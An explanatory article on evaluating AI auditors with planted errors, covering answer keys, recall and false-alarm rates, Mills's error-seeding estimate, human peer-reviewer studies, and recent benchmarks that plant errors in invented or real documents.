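# Testing AI auditors with planted errors: how the benchmarks are built, how experts check them, and whether results hold for real records

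## What it means to test an AI auditor with planted errors

An AI auditor is an AI system that reads documents or records and reports errors or inconsistencies in them. It is usually a large language model given instructions and a source to check against. In a clinic, it may compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation and report that the note gives the wrong dose or leaves out an allergy. In an accounts office, it may check a ledger against the invoices behind its entries. A journal editor may use one to check whether the claims in a manuscript's text agree with its tables. Some auditors list their findings with the location of each, while others only pass or flag the document as a whole.

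A hospital or firm that relies on an AI auditor needs to know what share of errors it catches and how often it flags something that is correct. Testers often find out by deliberately putting an error into a document and seeing whether the auditor reports it. This is a planted error, also called an injected, seeded or synthetic error. A natural error is one made in ordinary work, such as by a tired clerk or a language model drafting a note. An auditor that finds planted errors may not find natural ones equally well, and software engineers were already debating a version of this problem in the 1970s.

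### Why real records lack a complete answer key

To score an auditor, a tester needs an answer key that lists the errors counted as present and where they are. Nobody has a complete key for a real record. Someone can read the record and write down every mistake they notice, but they will miss some, and the auditor's score then depends on which ones they missed. Suppose an accountant finds six errors in a ledger, and an auditor reports five of them along with three other problems. Those three may be false alarms or errors the accountant missed. Checking them against the invoices can show which they are, but not how many errors both the accountant and the auditor missed.

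Public records of known mistakes have the same gap. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, reviewed earlier attempts to build answer keys from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published research. Retraction notes often do not specify the exact error. A withdrawn preprint may never have passed peer review, so it can contain errors besides the one given for its withdrawal. Comments on PubPeer sometimes rest on a misreading. In medicine, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared clinician-written reference notes in public datasets with the transcripts and found errors in the notes.

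A tester who plants an error knows what it is and where it is before the auditor reads anything. The tester can also decide how serious the errors should be and plant as many as the statistical analysis requires. The tester keeps a copy of each document without the planted error. If the auditor flags the altered document and passes the unaltered copy, the edit must have caused the difference, although the auditor could be reacting to an artefact of the edit, such as a break in the flow of the text, rather than to the error itself. Fox and colleagues built their benchmark from 500 such pairs, each differing by a single error.

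The resulting key lists only the planted errors, so if a paper already contains a serious mistake and the auditor reports it, the tester will mark a correct finding as wrong. Xi and colleagues tried to limit this risk by planting errors only in papers that a major machine learning conference had accepted, reasoning that peer review had removed some of the mistakes. Planting can also fail. Clinical notes can state the same fact more than once, so deleting a sentence does not always delete the fact. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, a panel of language models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the rejected attempts left the fact in the note in some form or made the note read unnaturally.

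### The measures, worked on one small record

Suppose a shop receives thirteen invoices in a week and enters each one correctly in its ledger. This ledger is the clean twin. A tester copies it, plants four errors in the copy, and gives the copy and the invoices to an auditor.

| Change to the ledger | Kind of error | Auditor's response |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice for £180 appears as £810 | Commission | Found |
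| One entry carries the wrong supplier's name | Commission | Found |
| A new entry for £95 has no invoice behind it | Commission | Found |
| The entry for one invoice is gone | Omission | Missed |

A commission is an error of added or altered content, and an omission is an error of missing information. The auditor in the example found three of the four planted errors and also flagged two correct entries.

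Recall is the share of the errors in the answer key that the auditor finds, here three out of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of the auditor's flags that point to real errors, here three out of five, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free items that the auditor flags. The altered ledger still has thirteen entries, since the tester added one and deleted one, and ten of them are correct. The auditor flagged two of those ten, so the rate is 20%. Many studies instead run the auditor on a set of clean twins and count how many whole documents it flags, so an auditor that flags 4 of 50 clean ledgers has a false-alarm rate of 8%.

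Somebody also has to decide what counts as finding an error. If the auditor writes only that the total for the week looks high, has it found the £810? In large benchmarks an LLM judge, a language model that compares each finding with the answer key, often makes that decision. (Fox and colleagues use "judge" in their title for the auditing model itself.)

Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, since an auditor that flags everything finds every error. Two of the auditors that Fox and colleagues tested each gave a yes-or-no answer to whether a clinical note was faithful to the consultation and complete. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a planted omission, but also about 32% of the clean notes, so recall alone would make them look more useful than they were. Precision also needs caution, because it depends on how many errors there are to find, and the tester chooses that number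 in a planted test.

The distinction between commission and omission matters because an auditor can be good at detecting one and nearly useless at detecting the other. Fox and colleagues had eight versions of an auditor, all running on one language model, score each flawed note and its clean twin. They then measured the share of pairs in which the flawed note got the lower score. An auditor that could not tell the two notes apart would get 0.50. The eight versions got between 0.79 and 0.94 on commissions and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Fox and colleagues favour the explanation that a wrong statement gives the model text to check against the transcript, whereas an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. Combining the results into a single figure for "errors found" would have hidden this difference, and the figure would have depended on the mix of errors planted.

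### Error seeding and its estimate

The practice comes from software testing. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known errors to a program and using them to estimate how many unknown ones it contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a technical report for the US Air Force, traces the suggestion to internal memoranda by Mills and compares it to how wildlife specialists count fish. They release marked fish into a lake, let them mix with the rest, and see what fraction of a later catch is marked. At about the same time the programmer Gerald Weinberg described a related scheme for training and motivating programmers. It had a precedent in air defence, where a surveillance system added artificial aircraft to radar screens to keep the operators alert and measure their performance.

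The estimate takes one line of algebra. A tester plants S errors in a program that contains an unknown number N of natural ones. A team then tests the program and finds s of the planted errors and n natural errors. If the team finds natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, then n/N = s/S, and so

N = nS/s.

Suppose the tester plants 20 errors and the team finds 16 of them, along with 8 natural errors. The team has found 80% of the planted errors, so its 8 natural errors should be 80% of the natural total. The estimated natural total is therefore 8 × 20/16 = 10, which leaves two natural errors unfound.

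If the planted errors were easier to find than the natural ones, the team might have found only 40% of the natural errors. The 8 it found would then imply a true total of 20, leaving 12 in the program rather than the 2 that the formula estimates. The team could not tell this from the counts. In general, if the team finds a share p of planted errors and a share q of natural ones, the formula returns about q/p times the true number. The estimate is half the true number in this example, and it would be double the true number if the team found planted errors half as often as natural ones.

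Chance can also distort the estimate when the numbers are small. In an example from *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a program has 80 natural errors and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 in total. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the estimate of natural errors is exactly 80. With 6 it drops to 63, and with 4 it rises to 105. *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983) repeats a rule of thumb that testers should expect to recover more than 20 planted errors before they treat the estimate as close to unbiased. Planting more errors reduces the effect of chance, but the estimate will still be wrong if the planted errors are easier or harder to find than the natural ones.

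In a survey for the US Navy, Farr considered the assumption that planted and natural errors are similar to be the method's biggest drawback. He thought it impossible to check, especially late in a project, when testers have already removed easy mistakes such as misspelled output and the remaining natural errors are subtle. The 1977 Air Force report had described a related problem. If testers can find only the easier natural errors, the formula estimates the number of those errors and omits the harder ones. One remedy in that report is to sort errors by difficulty and estimate the number in each class separately, which works as long as someone can tell which class an error belongs to.

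*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, returns to the example of the lake. The wildlife service marks 1,000 chub, and fishermen later report catching 50 marked chub and 300 unmarked ones, so the lake holds about 6,000 unmarked chub. The marked chub can be used to estimate the number of trout only if the two fish are equally easy to catch. In this comparison, planted errors are the chub and real errors are the trout. The service could solve the problem by marking some trout, but a tester can't do the same with unknown natural errors, because an error is no longer unknown once someone has found it.

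There has been at least one direct experiment. In *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, the experimenters took 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written for the same task, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured difficulty by how long a version ran, on average, before it failed. Planted errors ranged from easy to very hard, and so did the errors the programmers had made themselves. The experimenters took this as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally difficult to find. I would be more reserved

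 about that, since two wide ranges can overlap and still have quite different averages. The assumption that errors within each kind are equally hard did fail, and now and then a planted error corrected a natural one. If a tester can make planted errors as hard or as easy as they like, then the p in the calculation above is partly the tester's own choice.

People who test AI auditors usually want to know an auditor's recall on real records, rather than how many errors remain in a file, but they usually have only its recall on planted errors. Treating the two recall figures as equal relies on the same assumption as Mills's formula, that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. An auditor that finds 16 of 20 planted errors has a recall of 80% on the test, but if it is half as likely to find natural errors, its recall in use is 40%. Only a matched comparison, which tests the same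 auditor on planted and natural errors in the same kind of document, can measure this gap directly.

### Planted errors and human reviewers

Researchers used planted errors to test people long before they used them to test language models. In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the medical journal BMJ and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on two of the errors on average. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number of errors they found.

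*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received three test papers, each with nine major and five minor planted methodological errors. Between papers, some reviewers had face-to-face training, some had a self-teaching package, and a control group had neither. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, a recall of 29%. The averages on the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0, and training had only a slight effect. Some errors were much easier to find than others. In all three papers, reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

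These reviewers were writing ordinary journal reviews, which is a different task from looking for errors, and what a reviewer is asked to do may matter a good deal. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models did poorly at finding the flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked to find errors.

A more recent study comes closer to the work of an AI auditor. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by an AI system, and four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that, for each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The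 study counted an error as detected only if the physician's edits removed it, so a physician who noticed an error but left it in would count as having missed it.

Fox and colleagues use that study as a rough human baseline. Its physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors, while the language models Fox and colleagues tested did far worse on omissions than on commissions. The two studies used different tasks and documents, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds up, a planted error can be of ordinary difficulty for a person but nearly undetectable for a model, and a tester who judges difficulty from their own reading will misjudge it.

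The human results also suggest that an answer key based on one competent reviewer's reading of a real document would omit most of its serious errors, since reviewers reported only about three in ten. That rate is for planted errors, though, and reviewers may do better or worse on the mistakes that authors make themselves.

### Three positions on planted errors

Some argue that planted errors are the right test because only they give the tester a known answer and a copy of the document without the error, in as many cases as the test requires. Others argue that only natural errors will do, because those are what the auditor will meet in use and planted ones may not be equally hard to find. A third group accepts planted errors once experts have checked that each one is a real error, that it resembles mistakes people or AI systems make, and that the rest of the document is sound.

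## The case for planted errors in invented records

A tester who invents the whole record, as well as the error in it, has the most control over the test. People who favour this method usually begin their case with the answer key. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, a study of AI tools for paperwork in financial firms, argues that a wrong key is the one mistake no later check can catch. If the person preparing the key from a real fund prospectus misreads the management fee, for example, every later step compares the tool's answers with the wrong number. Ahuja has a script choose the fee first, write the document around it and save the same number as the key, so that the truth is "the input to the document, not a reading of it". *Beyond Imitation* (2026) instead plants contradictions in real research papers, which means the tester knows which errors were added but not which ones the papers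 already contained.

The main practical reason to invent records is confidentiality. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) used invented accounting files because regulated firms do not permit controlled experiments on client documents. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) paired published statements from S&P 500 companies with underlying transactions invented by GPT-4, since companies keep most such data confidential. Public archives are a poor substitute. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026), which describes software that simulates a company and its paperwork, points out that the Enron emails are still the standard corporate collection. They are two decades old, come from one very unhealthy company, and have no accompanying invoices or incident records.

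The tester can also plant the errors a study needs. Boston and colleagues wanted five types of error at four levels of difficulty, with five examples of each combination. An archive of real mistakes is unlikely to hold five very hard price errors and five very hard quantity errors in otherwise similar files. Providing an error-free version of each file takes almost no extra work, since the tester has already built it. New documents also cannot have been in a model's training data, which is why *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) used 240 clinical cases written from scratch.

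Invented records also help in testing for omissions, which the models tested by Fox and colleagues handled badly. If an email is missing from a real archive, somebody may have deleted it, or nobody may have written it. In Flynt's simulation, a customer writes only when an event gives them a reason to, and the program logs any email that staff fail to act on, so the reason for any silence is known. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a database for invented leases that lists the clauses each lease lacks as well as those it contains.

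### One case, step by step

For example, an invented manufacturer's financial year might end on 31 December. Its auditor has to look for unrecorded liabilities, which are debts that existed at the year end but do not appear in the books. Auditors usually do this by going through invoices and payments from the first weeks of January and working out which belong to the old year.

The tester first decides the facts. On 12 December the company orders 400 steel brackets at £12 each, and they arrive on 29 December. The supplier's invoice for £4,800 is dated 3 January, and the company pays it on 31 January. Because the brackets arrive before the year ends, the company owes the £4,800 on 31 December, whatever the date on the invoice.

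The next step is to create the documents: a purchase order, a goods-received note, the invoice, a January bank statement, and a list of liabilities at the year end. A script can fill in templates, or a language model can write each document from the facts that document needs. In this version, the clean twin, the list of liabilities has a line for the brackets and a total of £52,300.

To plant the error, the tester copies the file and deletes the line for the brackets from the list. A bookkeeper who enters purchases by invoice date would make the same omission. The tester must also change the total from £52,300 to £47,500. Otherwise the remaining lines would not add up to the total, and an auditor could report a faulty sum without ever opening the goods-received note. If the file includes a general ledger, the tester must remove both sides of the purchase entry, because the bookkeeper would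 have left it out there too. The goods-received note, the invoice and the bank statement stay unchanged because they are the evidence that the debt existed. "Change one fact in one document" therefore often means also changing everything the bookkeeper would have calculated from that fact.

The tester then checks that nothing else in the file conflicts. *WorkGenesis* (2026), a paper on workplace files for AI agents, instructs the language model to re-open every file it has written, check the totals, and confirm that anything one file refers to exists in the others.

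Last, the tester logs the change, and the log becomes the answer key. For this case it would list the type of error, the document, the missing £4,800 and the papers that prove the debt. Boston and colleagues keep a log like this for every set of files, and a separate program confirmed that each planted error was in its logged location. To make a harder version later, the tester can shrink the amount or move the delivery date into a carrier's record without changing the rest of the file.

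### Scripts and language models as writers

Ahuja used a script instead of a language model to write the records. The script starts from a fixed seed, a number that makes its random choices repeatable, so anyone who runs it gets the same files, byte for byte. A script works for forms and account statements, but clinical notes, policies and customer conversations need more varied sentences, so benchmark builders often use a language model for those.

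The model may invent facts as it writes. In OrgForge, ordinary code decides what happens in the simulated company, including which system failed, who was on call and which customer complained, and it writes each event to a log. The language model turns the relevant facts into a chat message or a report, but it cannot alter the log. A 60-day simulation produced 4,788 documents. Flynt compared OrgForge with a chain of language models over ten simulated incidents and found that OrgForge's text matched the true facts better, by 0.46 on a scale that runs to 1. When one model in the chain made up a fact, the documents that followed repeated it. Because such files agree with each other but not with the answer key, even a perfect reader would get the answer wrong.

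Language models also make it harder to get a true clean twin. Two OrgForge runs from the same seed share their main events but not their wording. If a tester plants an error in the facts and has the model write everything again, the two files will differ in hundreds of places, any of which could affect the auditor. The tester can instead edit the finished text, but a model doing the editing may change more than intended.

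*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) has this problem with its 50 legal documents, which a language model wrote for a fictional aerospace company. One prompt has the model pick out a specific, factual sentence. Another has it write a flat contradiction, without softening words such as "however" or "may". A third has it blend the contradiction into the document, away from the original sentence, and lets it rephrase the rest. A filter then discards the result if its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model, rises too much. The limit is about 5% for a contradiction within one document. The filter catches clumsy writing but not a rephrased clause that now means something different, so the original and altered documents may differ by more than the planted contradiction.

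Other projects use similar methods. *CompliBench* (2026) uses a language model to expand real guidelines for contact-centre staff into many variants, then tests whether LLM judges can spot the breaches of those guidelines in model-written conversations. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) offers invented patient histories for testing tools that draft discharge summaries, among other uses.

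A model told to plant a particular error does not always do it. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes reports that GPT-4 wrote with one specified error in each. A radiologist and a trainee checked 198 of them. They agreed that GPT-4 had planted the intended error in 95% (63 of 66) of the reports meant to confuse left and right, but in only 63% of those meant to contain a negation error and 8 of 14 meant to contain one type of error about changes over time. Wang and colleagues reason that GPT-4's labels are easy to keep accurate because GPT-4 inserted the errors, but they also checked the errors by hand, and the radiology results suggest relying on that check.

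Model-written records can also look right but contain details that are wrong. For *Almost Clinical* (2026), a professor of mental health nursing read a sample of model-written health records. She or he found the structure and vocabulary suitable and the patient stories mostly realistic, but many details did not match clinical practice, and some of the wording was closer to research papers and teaching materials than to real notes. Crude prompts produce worse records. The first prompts tried for *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a set of compliance documents, produced obvious, unrealistic violations.

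### What recent builds have found

Two other sets of invented records are more elaborate. Lu, Zheng and Han simulated a lung-cancer trial to test a checking tool called PROVE (*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, 2026). Huang, Babu and colleagues invented the complete files of six company audits (*FinancialAuditBench*, 2026).

| Build | Invented record | Planted errors | Error-free versions |
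|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja | Fund documents and account statements, written by a script | A break in half of the account statements | The other half of the statements |
| Lu and colleagues | Ten sets of trial results, from raw data to finished tables | 15 in each set | A twin for each set |
| Boston and colleagues | 120 bundles of ten accounting files | One in each of 100 bundles | A twin for each of the 100, and 20 more clean bundles |
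| Mantravadi and colleagues | 50 legal documents, written by a language model | Contradictions within and between documents | The original text, before rephrasing |
| Huang and colleagues | Six audits with an average of 179 files each | None | Not applicable |

An exact answer key lets a tester score whether an AI tool gets the size of an error right, which yes-or-no labels do not. In one of the six tasks in Ahuja's study, the tool has to decide whether an account's closing balance follows from its opening balance and 15 to 24 transactions and, if it does not, give the difference. One open-weights model was right 93% of the time across all six tasks but only 32% of the time on this one. It did about as well as chance at deciding whether the account balanced, and far worse at giving the amount.

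Ahuja also published six real fund documents next to the invented ones so that readers can judge the resemblance. The invented documents have no scanning marks, broken tables or inconsistent drafting, so Ahuja calls the scores on them an upper bound on what the tools would achieve with real filings. This is plausible, but the study does not test it. Two of its tasks used real filings, and accuracy was 96% for summarising them and 88% for comparing them, against 80% for the invented account statements. The tasks are too different for these figures to show whether real filings are harder.

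Lu and colleagues simulated their trial from individual patients' data up to the finished tables, then planted discrepancies in a copy of the tables. They left the underlying data intact, so a reviewer could often expose a false figure by recalculating it. PROVE runs a library of programmed checks, for example that a percentage agrees with its count, and can use a language model to work out what each row of a table means. When the tables used the labels the checks were written for, PROVE found every discrepancy and raised no false alarms on the clean copies. When the researchers reworded the labels, it found 47% of the discrepancies without the language model and 99% with it. Seven biostatisticians, each given up to an hour with one set of results, also found 47% on average.

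Lu and colleagues explain that the 99% needs careful reading, because they drew the planted discrepancies from the same classes of error that PROVE's checks cover. The perfect score with standard labels therefore confirms that the checks work as programmed, and the 99% confirms that the language model can handle new wording. Neither score measures how many errors in real trial reports would fall outside the library. The freedom to choose the errors is one of the method's attractions, but it also favoured PROVE in the comparison with people. The biostatisticians were looking for anything wrong in the tables, while PROVE had a list of possible errors that was certain to include the planted ones.

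Huang and colleagues worked on a different weakness, that invented companies may not resemble real ones. They generate each company from a network of about 250 variables in which some values determine others. The industry, for instance, sets the range from which the program draws revenue and the ratio of payroll to revenue. The program multiplies the two to get the payroll, and every document that mentions payroll uses that figure.

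For some of the variables, the ranges come from real audits. Publishing even a simple count can reveal something about one client to a person who already knows about the others, so the researchers used differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on that risk. Suppose they count how many past audits had a payroll between 20% and 30% of revenue. Each audit can add at most one to the count, and the program adds random noise before it releases the result, so nobody can be sure from the result whether a particular client was included. Let D be the collection of audits, D′ the same collection with one audit added or removed, M the noisy calculation, and S any set of possible results. The calculation is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

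Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Huang and colleagues report an ε of about 3.65 and a δ of 1 in 100,000 across all the statistics they used. Since e^3.65 is about 38, including one client's audit can make any given result at most about 38 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. This worst-case limit is not especially low. More noise would lower it but make the statistics less accurate.

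The researchers thought these ranges were a better starting point than ones proposed by a language model or taken from public data, though they did not measure the difference. They also found that without confidential documents for comparison, auditors could not always judge whether a detail was realistic, such as the proportion of raw material that a mid-sized manufacturer wastes. This is a problem for any benchmark that relies on experts to approve invented records by reading them.

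Planted errors can be unrealistic even when the invented company is realistic. FinancialAuditBench avoids this problem by planting none. In its 45 review tasks, an AI system has to correct any errors in an audit spreadsheet that another AI system has filled in, so the errors are natural even though the record is invented. Thirteen of the 45 spreadsheets passed before review, and 28 passed after review by Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models tested. Because the errors were not planted, nobody has a full list of them. The scoring covers an average of ten points per spreadsheet, and Huang and colleagues warn that a spreadsheet can pass and still have mistakes elsewhere.

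### Contradictions that nobody planted

The log of planted errors is a complete answer key only if the rest of the record has no errors. Mantravadi and colleagues planned to plant at most one contradiction per document, for a maximum of 50, but their table of contradictions by type adds up to 104. Some of the surplus may come from single planted sentences that contradict several others. The researchers also report that unintended conflicts, such as clashing dates, sometimes arose.

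Such conflicts distort the scores. Suppose an auditor reads 50 supposedly clean documents, of which 5 contain an accidental contradiction, and it flags those 5 and 2 others. The tester will record 7 false alarms in 50, or 14%, when the true rate is 2 in 45, or about 4%. These miscounts penalise an auditor more the better it is at finding contradictions. Comparing each flawed document with its twin gives some protection, because an accidental contradiction will usually be in both.

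Mantravadi and colleagues dealt with the problem by relabelling. They ran three automatic detectors over the documents, added the planted contradictions to the results, and had people judge all 406 resulting pairs of statements. The annotators agreed about 95% of the time, but they never saw conflicts that no detector had flagged and nobody had planted. Having people read the whole documents would not reliably catch those conflicts either. In a separate evaluation, human readers noticed contradictions in only 43% of cases. Relabelling also makes the answer key depend on somebody's reading of the text, which Ahuja wanted to avoid.

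Huang and colleagues leave the inconsistencies in FinancialAuditBench uncorrected. They acknowledge that some documents contradict each other and that some transactions are in the wrong accounts, and they do not score the parts of a spreadsheet that these faults affect. This approach takes little work, and AI systems do not lose marks for the builders' mistakes. However, systems also get no credit for noticing those mistakes, and the approach works only for faults that the builders have found themselves.

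Having another language model search for the errors helps only partly. *MeditronFO* (2026), which covers model-written data for training medical AI, reports that a clinician found factual errors in 6 of 60 items. Two language models that judged the same items each caught 3 of the 6. The sample is very small, but it gives no reason to think that a document is free of errors because a model approved it.

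Scripts avoid most accidental contradictions, but they can still produce a wrong key. In one of Ahuja's tasks, which involved classifying investment clients under European rules, a client's figures fell below every legal threshold, but the key recorded that they met them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed, and the error was found only because a result looked implausible. Ahuja now derives the answers a second time from the finished documents wherever a program can do so, but has no such check for answers that depend on legal judgment, so a script's author could still misapply the law to correct figures.

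### When the system under test is broken

Boston and colleagues had one of the most orderly designs of the group. Their bundles contained purchase orders, invoices, shipping documents, bank statements and similar files for the same search for unrecorded liabilities as in the brackets example. The researchers planted wrong totals, unit prices, quantities, supplier details and dates, ranging from large discrepancies to ones close to the threshold for counting as an error. All five types involve a value that is present but wrong, so none is quite like the missing £4,800.

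The system that read the bundles was an early version, and the researchers knew that two of its connections were faulty. One component treated every document as an invoice, including the bank statements. Another was meant to compare documents but never received any. The system reported no findings for any document, whether or not the bundle contained an error.

The study's main subject was monitors, programs that examine a system's internal records for signs of trouble. Boston and colleagues expected the monitors to behave differently on bundles with errors, but they behaved the same. Over 220 runs, the monitors produced 10,453 findings. Nearly all came from the component that treated everything as an invoice, at about 46 per run with or without a planted error. Another 220 came from a fault in the invented bundles. Hidden files created by macOS had doubled the declared number of documents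 from 10 to 20, so one monitor reported missing documents in every run.

The clean twins were useful here because a tester with only the 100 faulty bundles would have seen dozens of findings for each and might have mistaken some of them for detections. But the test could not show whether the language model inside the system could find any of the errors, or whether the "very hard" ones were harder than the "easy" ones. A sensible precaution is to try a few blatant errors first and hold back the graded ones until the system finds those.

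A complete failure like this is easy to see. But Boston and colleagues point out that some faults, such as a length limit that cuts off long documents, appear only under certain conditions. An auditor with that fault would still find errors in short files, and a tester could easily think the errors it missed in long files were just hard to find.

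## Planting errors in real documents

Many benchmark builders plant errors in existing documents. A published research paper already has a realistic length, an author's own style, and the notation, footnotes and side results that an auditor has to read through to reach an error, so the tester has to invent only the error. A real paper also has real references. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and some of the errors misreported what a cited paper had found. An auditor can often confirm such an error only by fetching the cited paper, which is impossible with a self-contained invented file.

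Research papers are a common choice because many authors post the LaTeX source, a text file that a program turns into the PDF. The tester can replace a paragraph in that file and produce a new PDF that looks like the original.

The original document may also contain natural errors that nobody has listed. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) measure recall but not precision because, they say, telling natural errors from false alarms takes expert readers. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their auditors on unaltered copies, then had language models and calculation programs sort the flags into real issues, false alarms and unclear cases. This only partly solves the problem, because the models can be wrong too. If an auditor may report only a few findings, natural errors can even lower its recall, because each one it reports leaves less room for planted errors.

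The originals are also public, so an auditor with web access could compare the two versions, and a language model may have read the original in training. Zubeldia and colleagues chose papers posted after the training cutoff of every model they used, but the next generation of models may have trained on those papers.

### A contradiction at each distance from a main claim

*Beyond Imitation*, by Teo, Yamada and colleagues, describes the Contradiction Benchmark, which uses 257 papers from five AI conferences. At first the researchers picked sentences at random and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the surrounding paragraph so that it contradicted the sentence. Sometimes the rewrite changed a claim in the abstract and sometimes a trivial detail of the experiments, and the researchers did not think these errors should count equally.

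They therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, map each paper first. The map is a graph, a set of points (nodes) with links between them. Each node is a claim, a piece of evidence, a method, a theorem or a detail of how the authors ran an experiment, and includes an exact quotation from the paper. Nearly every link means that one node supports another. The model also marks some claims as main claims. A node's distance is the smallest number of links between it and any main claim.

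Suppose a paper's main claim is that a new training method makes image classifiers more accurate. That claim is at distance 0. A table showing the improvement on one set of images supports the claim directly, so it is at distance 1. The experiment's settings support the table, so they are at distance 2.

For each distance in a paper, the researchers picked one node at random. GPT-4.1 rewrote the paragraph containing it to contradict the node's point, and a program put the new paragraph into the source file and produced a PDF. Each version has one contradiction, so a paper whose farthest node is at distance 4 yields five versions if they all compile. The 257 papers yielded 1,164 versions. In one, GPT-4.1 removed a scaling factor that the paper's method depends on from an equation. In another, it changed the claim that some improved algorithms needed no more computation than the originals to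 a claim that they needed more.

Several systems reviewed the 1,164 papers, producing too many reviews to read by hand, so Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as an LLM judge. They gave o3 each review with the original and altered paragraphs and asked whether the review had identified the contradiction. They repeated this ten times and averaged the answers.

A judge can credit a review that missed the error, or deny credit to one that found it. To measure the first kind of mistake, the researchers took reviews of 26 unaltered papers and asked the judge whether they had caught any of the 130 contradictions that the benchmark plants in the altered versions. The right answer was always no, and o3 gave it 99.9% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with outlines, which mention much more of a paper's content than reviews do. On these, o3 was right 97.4% of the time, GPT-4.1 92.6% and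 Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.4%. For example, one outline complained that the scaling factor in an equation was arbitrary, and GPT-4.1 counted this as noticing that the factor was missing.

To measure how often the judge misses a contradiction that a review did find, the researchers hand-picked 50 reviews that had found the contradiction. The judge agreed 86.8% of the time (its sensitivity), so the benchmark probably understates how much the systems find.

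The researchers' own system, Multi-Layered Review, performed best. It has Claude Sonnet 4 go over a paper three times before finishing its review. LLM-Review is an older, simpler system that runs on GPT-4.1.

| Distance from a main claim | Multi-Layered Review, four reviews | Multi-Layered Review, one review | LLM-Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 61% | 15% |
| 1 | 47% | 32% | 8% |
| 2 | 32% | 20% | 4% |
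| 3 | 27% | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 21% | 13% | 2% |
| 5 | 15% | 4% | 2% |
| All contradictions | 41% | 28% | 6% |

With four reviews, a contradiction counts as found if any of them identifies it. Recall rises again to 39% at distance 6, but only 18 papers have a contradiction there. Part of the gap between the two systems comes from the language model. When the researchers ran LLM-Review on Claude Sonnet 4 without cutting off long papers, it found 16%.

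The results of the judge's test allow a rough correction. Let r be the true share of contradictions found, s the judge's sensitivity, and f the rate at which it says yes when it should say no. The share it reports is then

m = rs + (1 − r)f, so r = (m − f)/(s − f).

For single reviews by the best system, m is 28.3% and s is 86.8%. If f is 0.1%, as in the test on reviews, the true share is about 33%. If f is closer to the 2.6% found with outlines, the true share is about 31%. The value of f matters more for a weak system. For LLM-Review, where m is 6.4%, the true share is 7.3% with the lower f and 4.5% with the higher one. These estimates assume that the 50 hand-picked successes were typical, but they may have been unusually clear.

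Teo and colleagues take the fall in recall with distance as a sign that distance is a good measure of how serious a contradiction is. But recall may also have fallen because the systems were writing general reviews, and a reviewer with room for a handful of points will usually mention a problem with the main claim before a wrong experimental setting. The systems may have been able to find some distant contradictions that they didn't report. Recall rose with repeated reviews and was still rising at six, the most the researchers tried, which fits this explanation.

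Zubeldia and colleagues graded severity by the size of the change instead of the importance of what it affected. A citation error was subtle if it slightly misquoted a value and blatant if it reversed the cited paper's conclusion. On this scale, a small change to a central result would rank below a large change to a footnote, whereas grading by importance would reverse the order. Recall generally rose with severity here too, though the three strongest auditors still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

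### Dozens of errors in one paper

Nguyen and colleagues planted far more errors in each paper. They took 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics, and made 3,365 edits, with a median of 46 per paper. The table gives the recall of the best auditor for each of their four types of error.

| Type of error | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | A plus sign in an equation becomes a minus sign | 47% |
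| Claim | The text now says that a higher prediction error means better predictions | 83% |
| Reasoning | A proof assumes the result it is meant to establish | 70% |
| Experimental | The authors treat a p-value of 0.20 as strong evidence of an effect | 85% |

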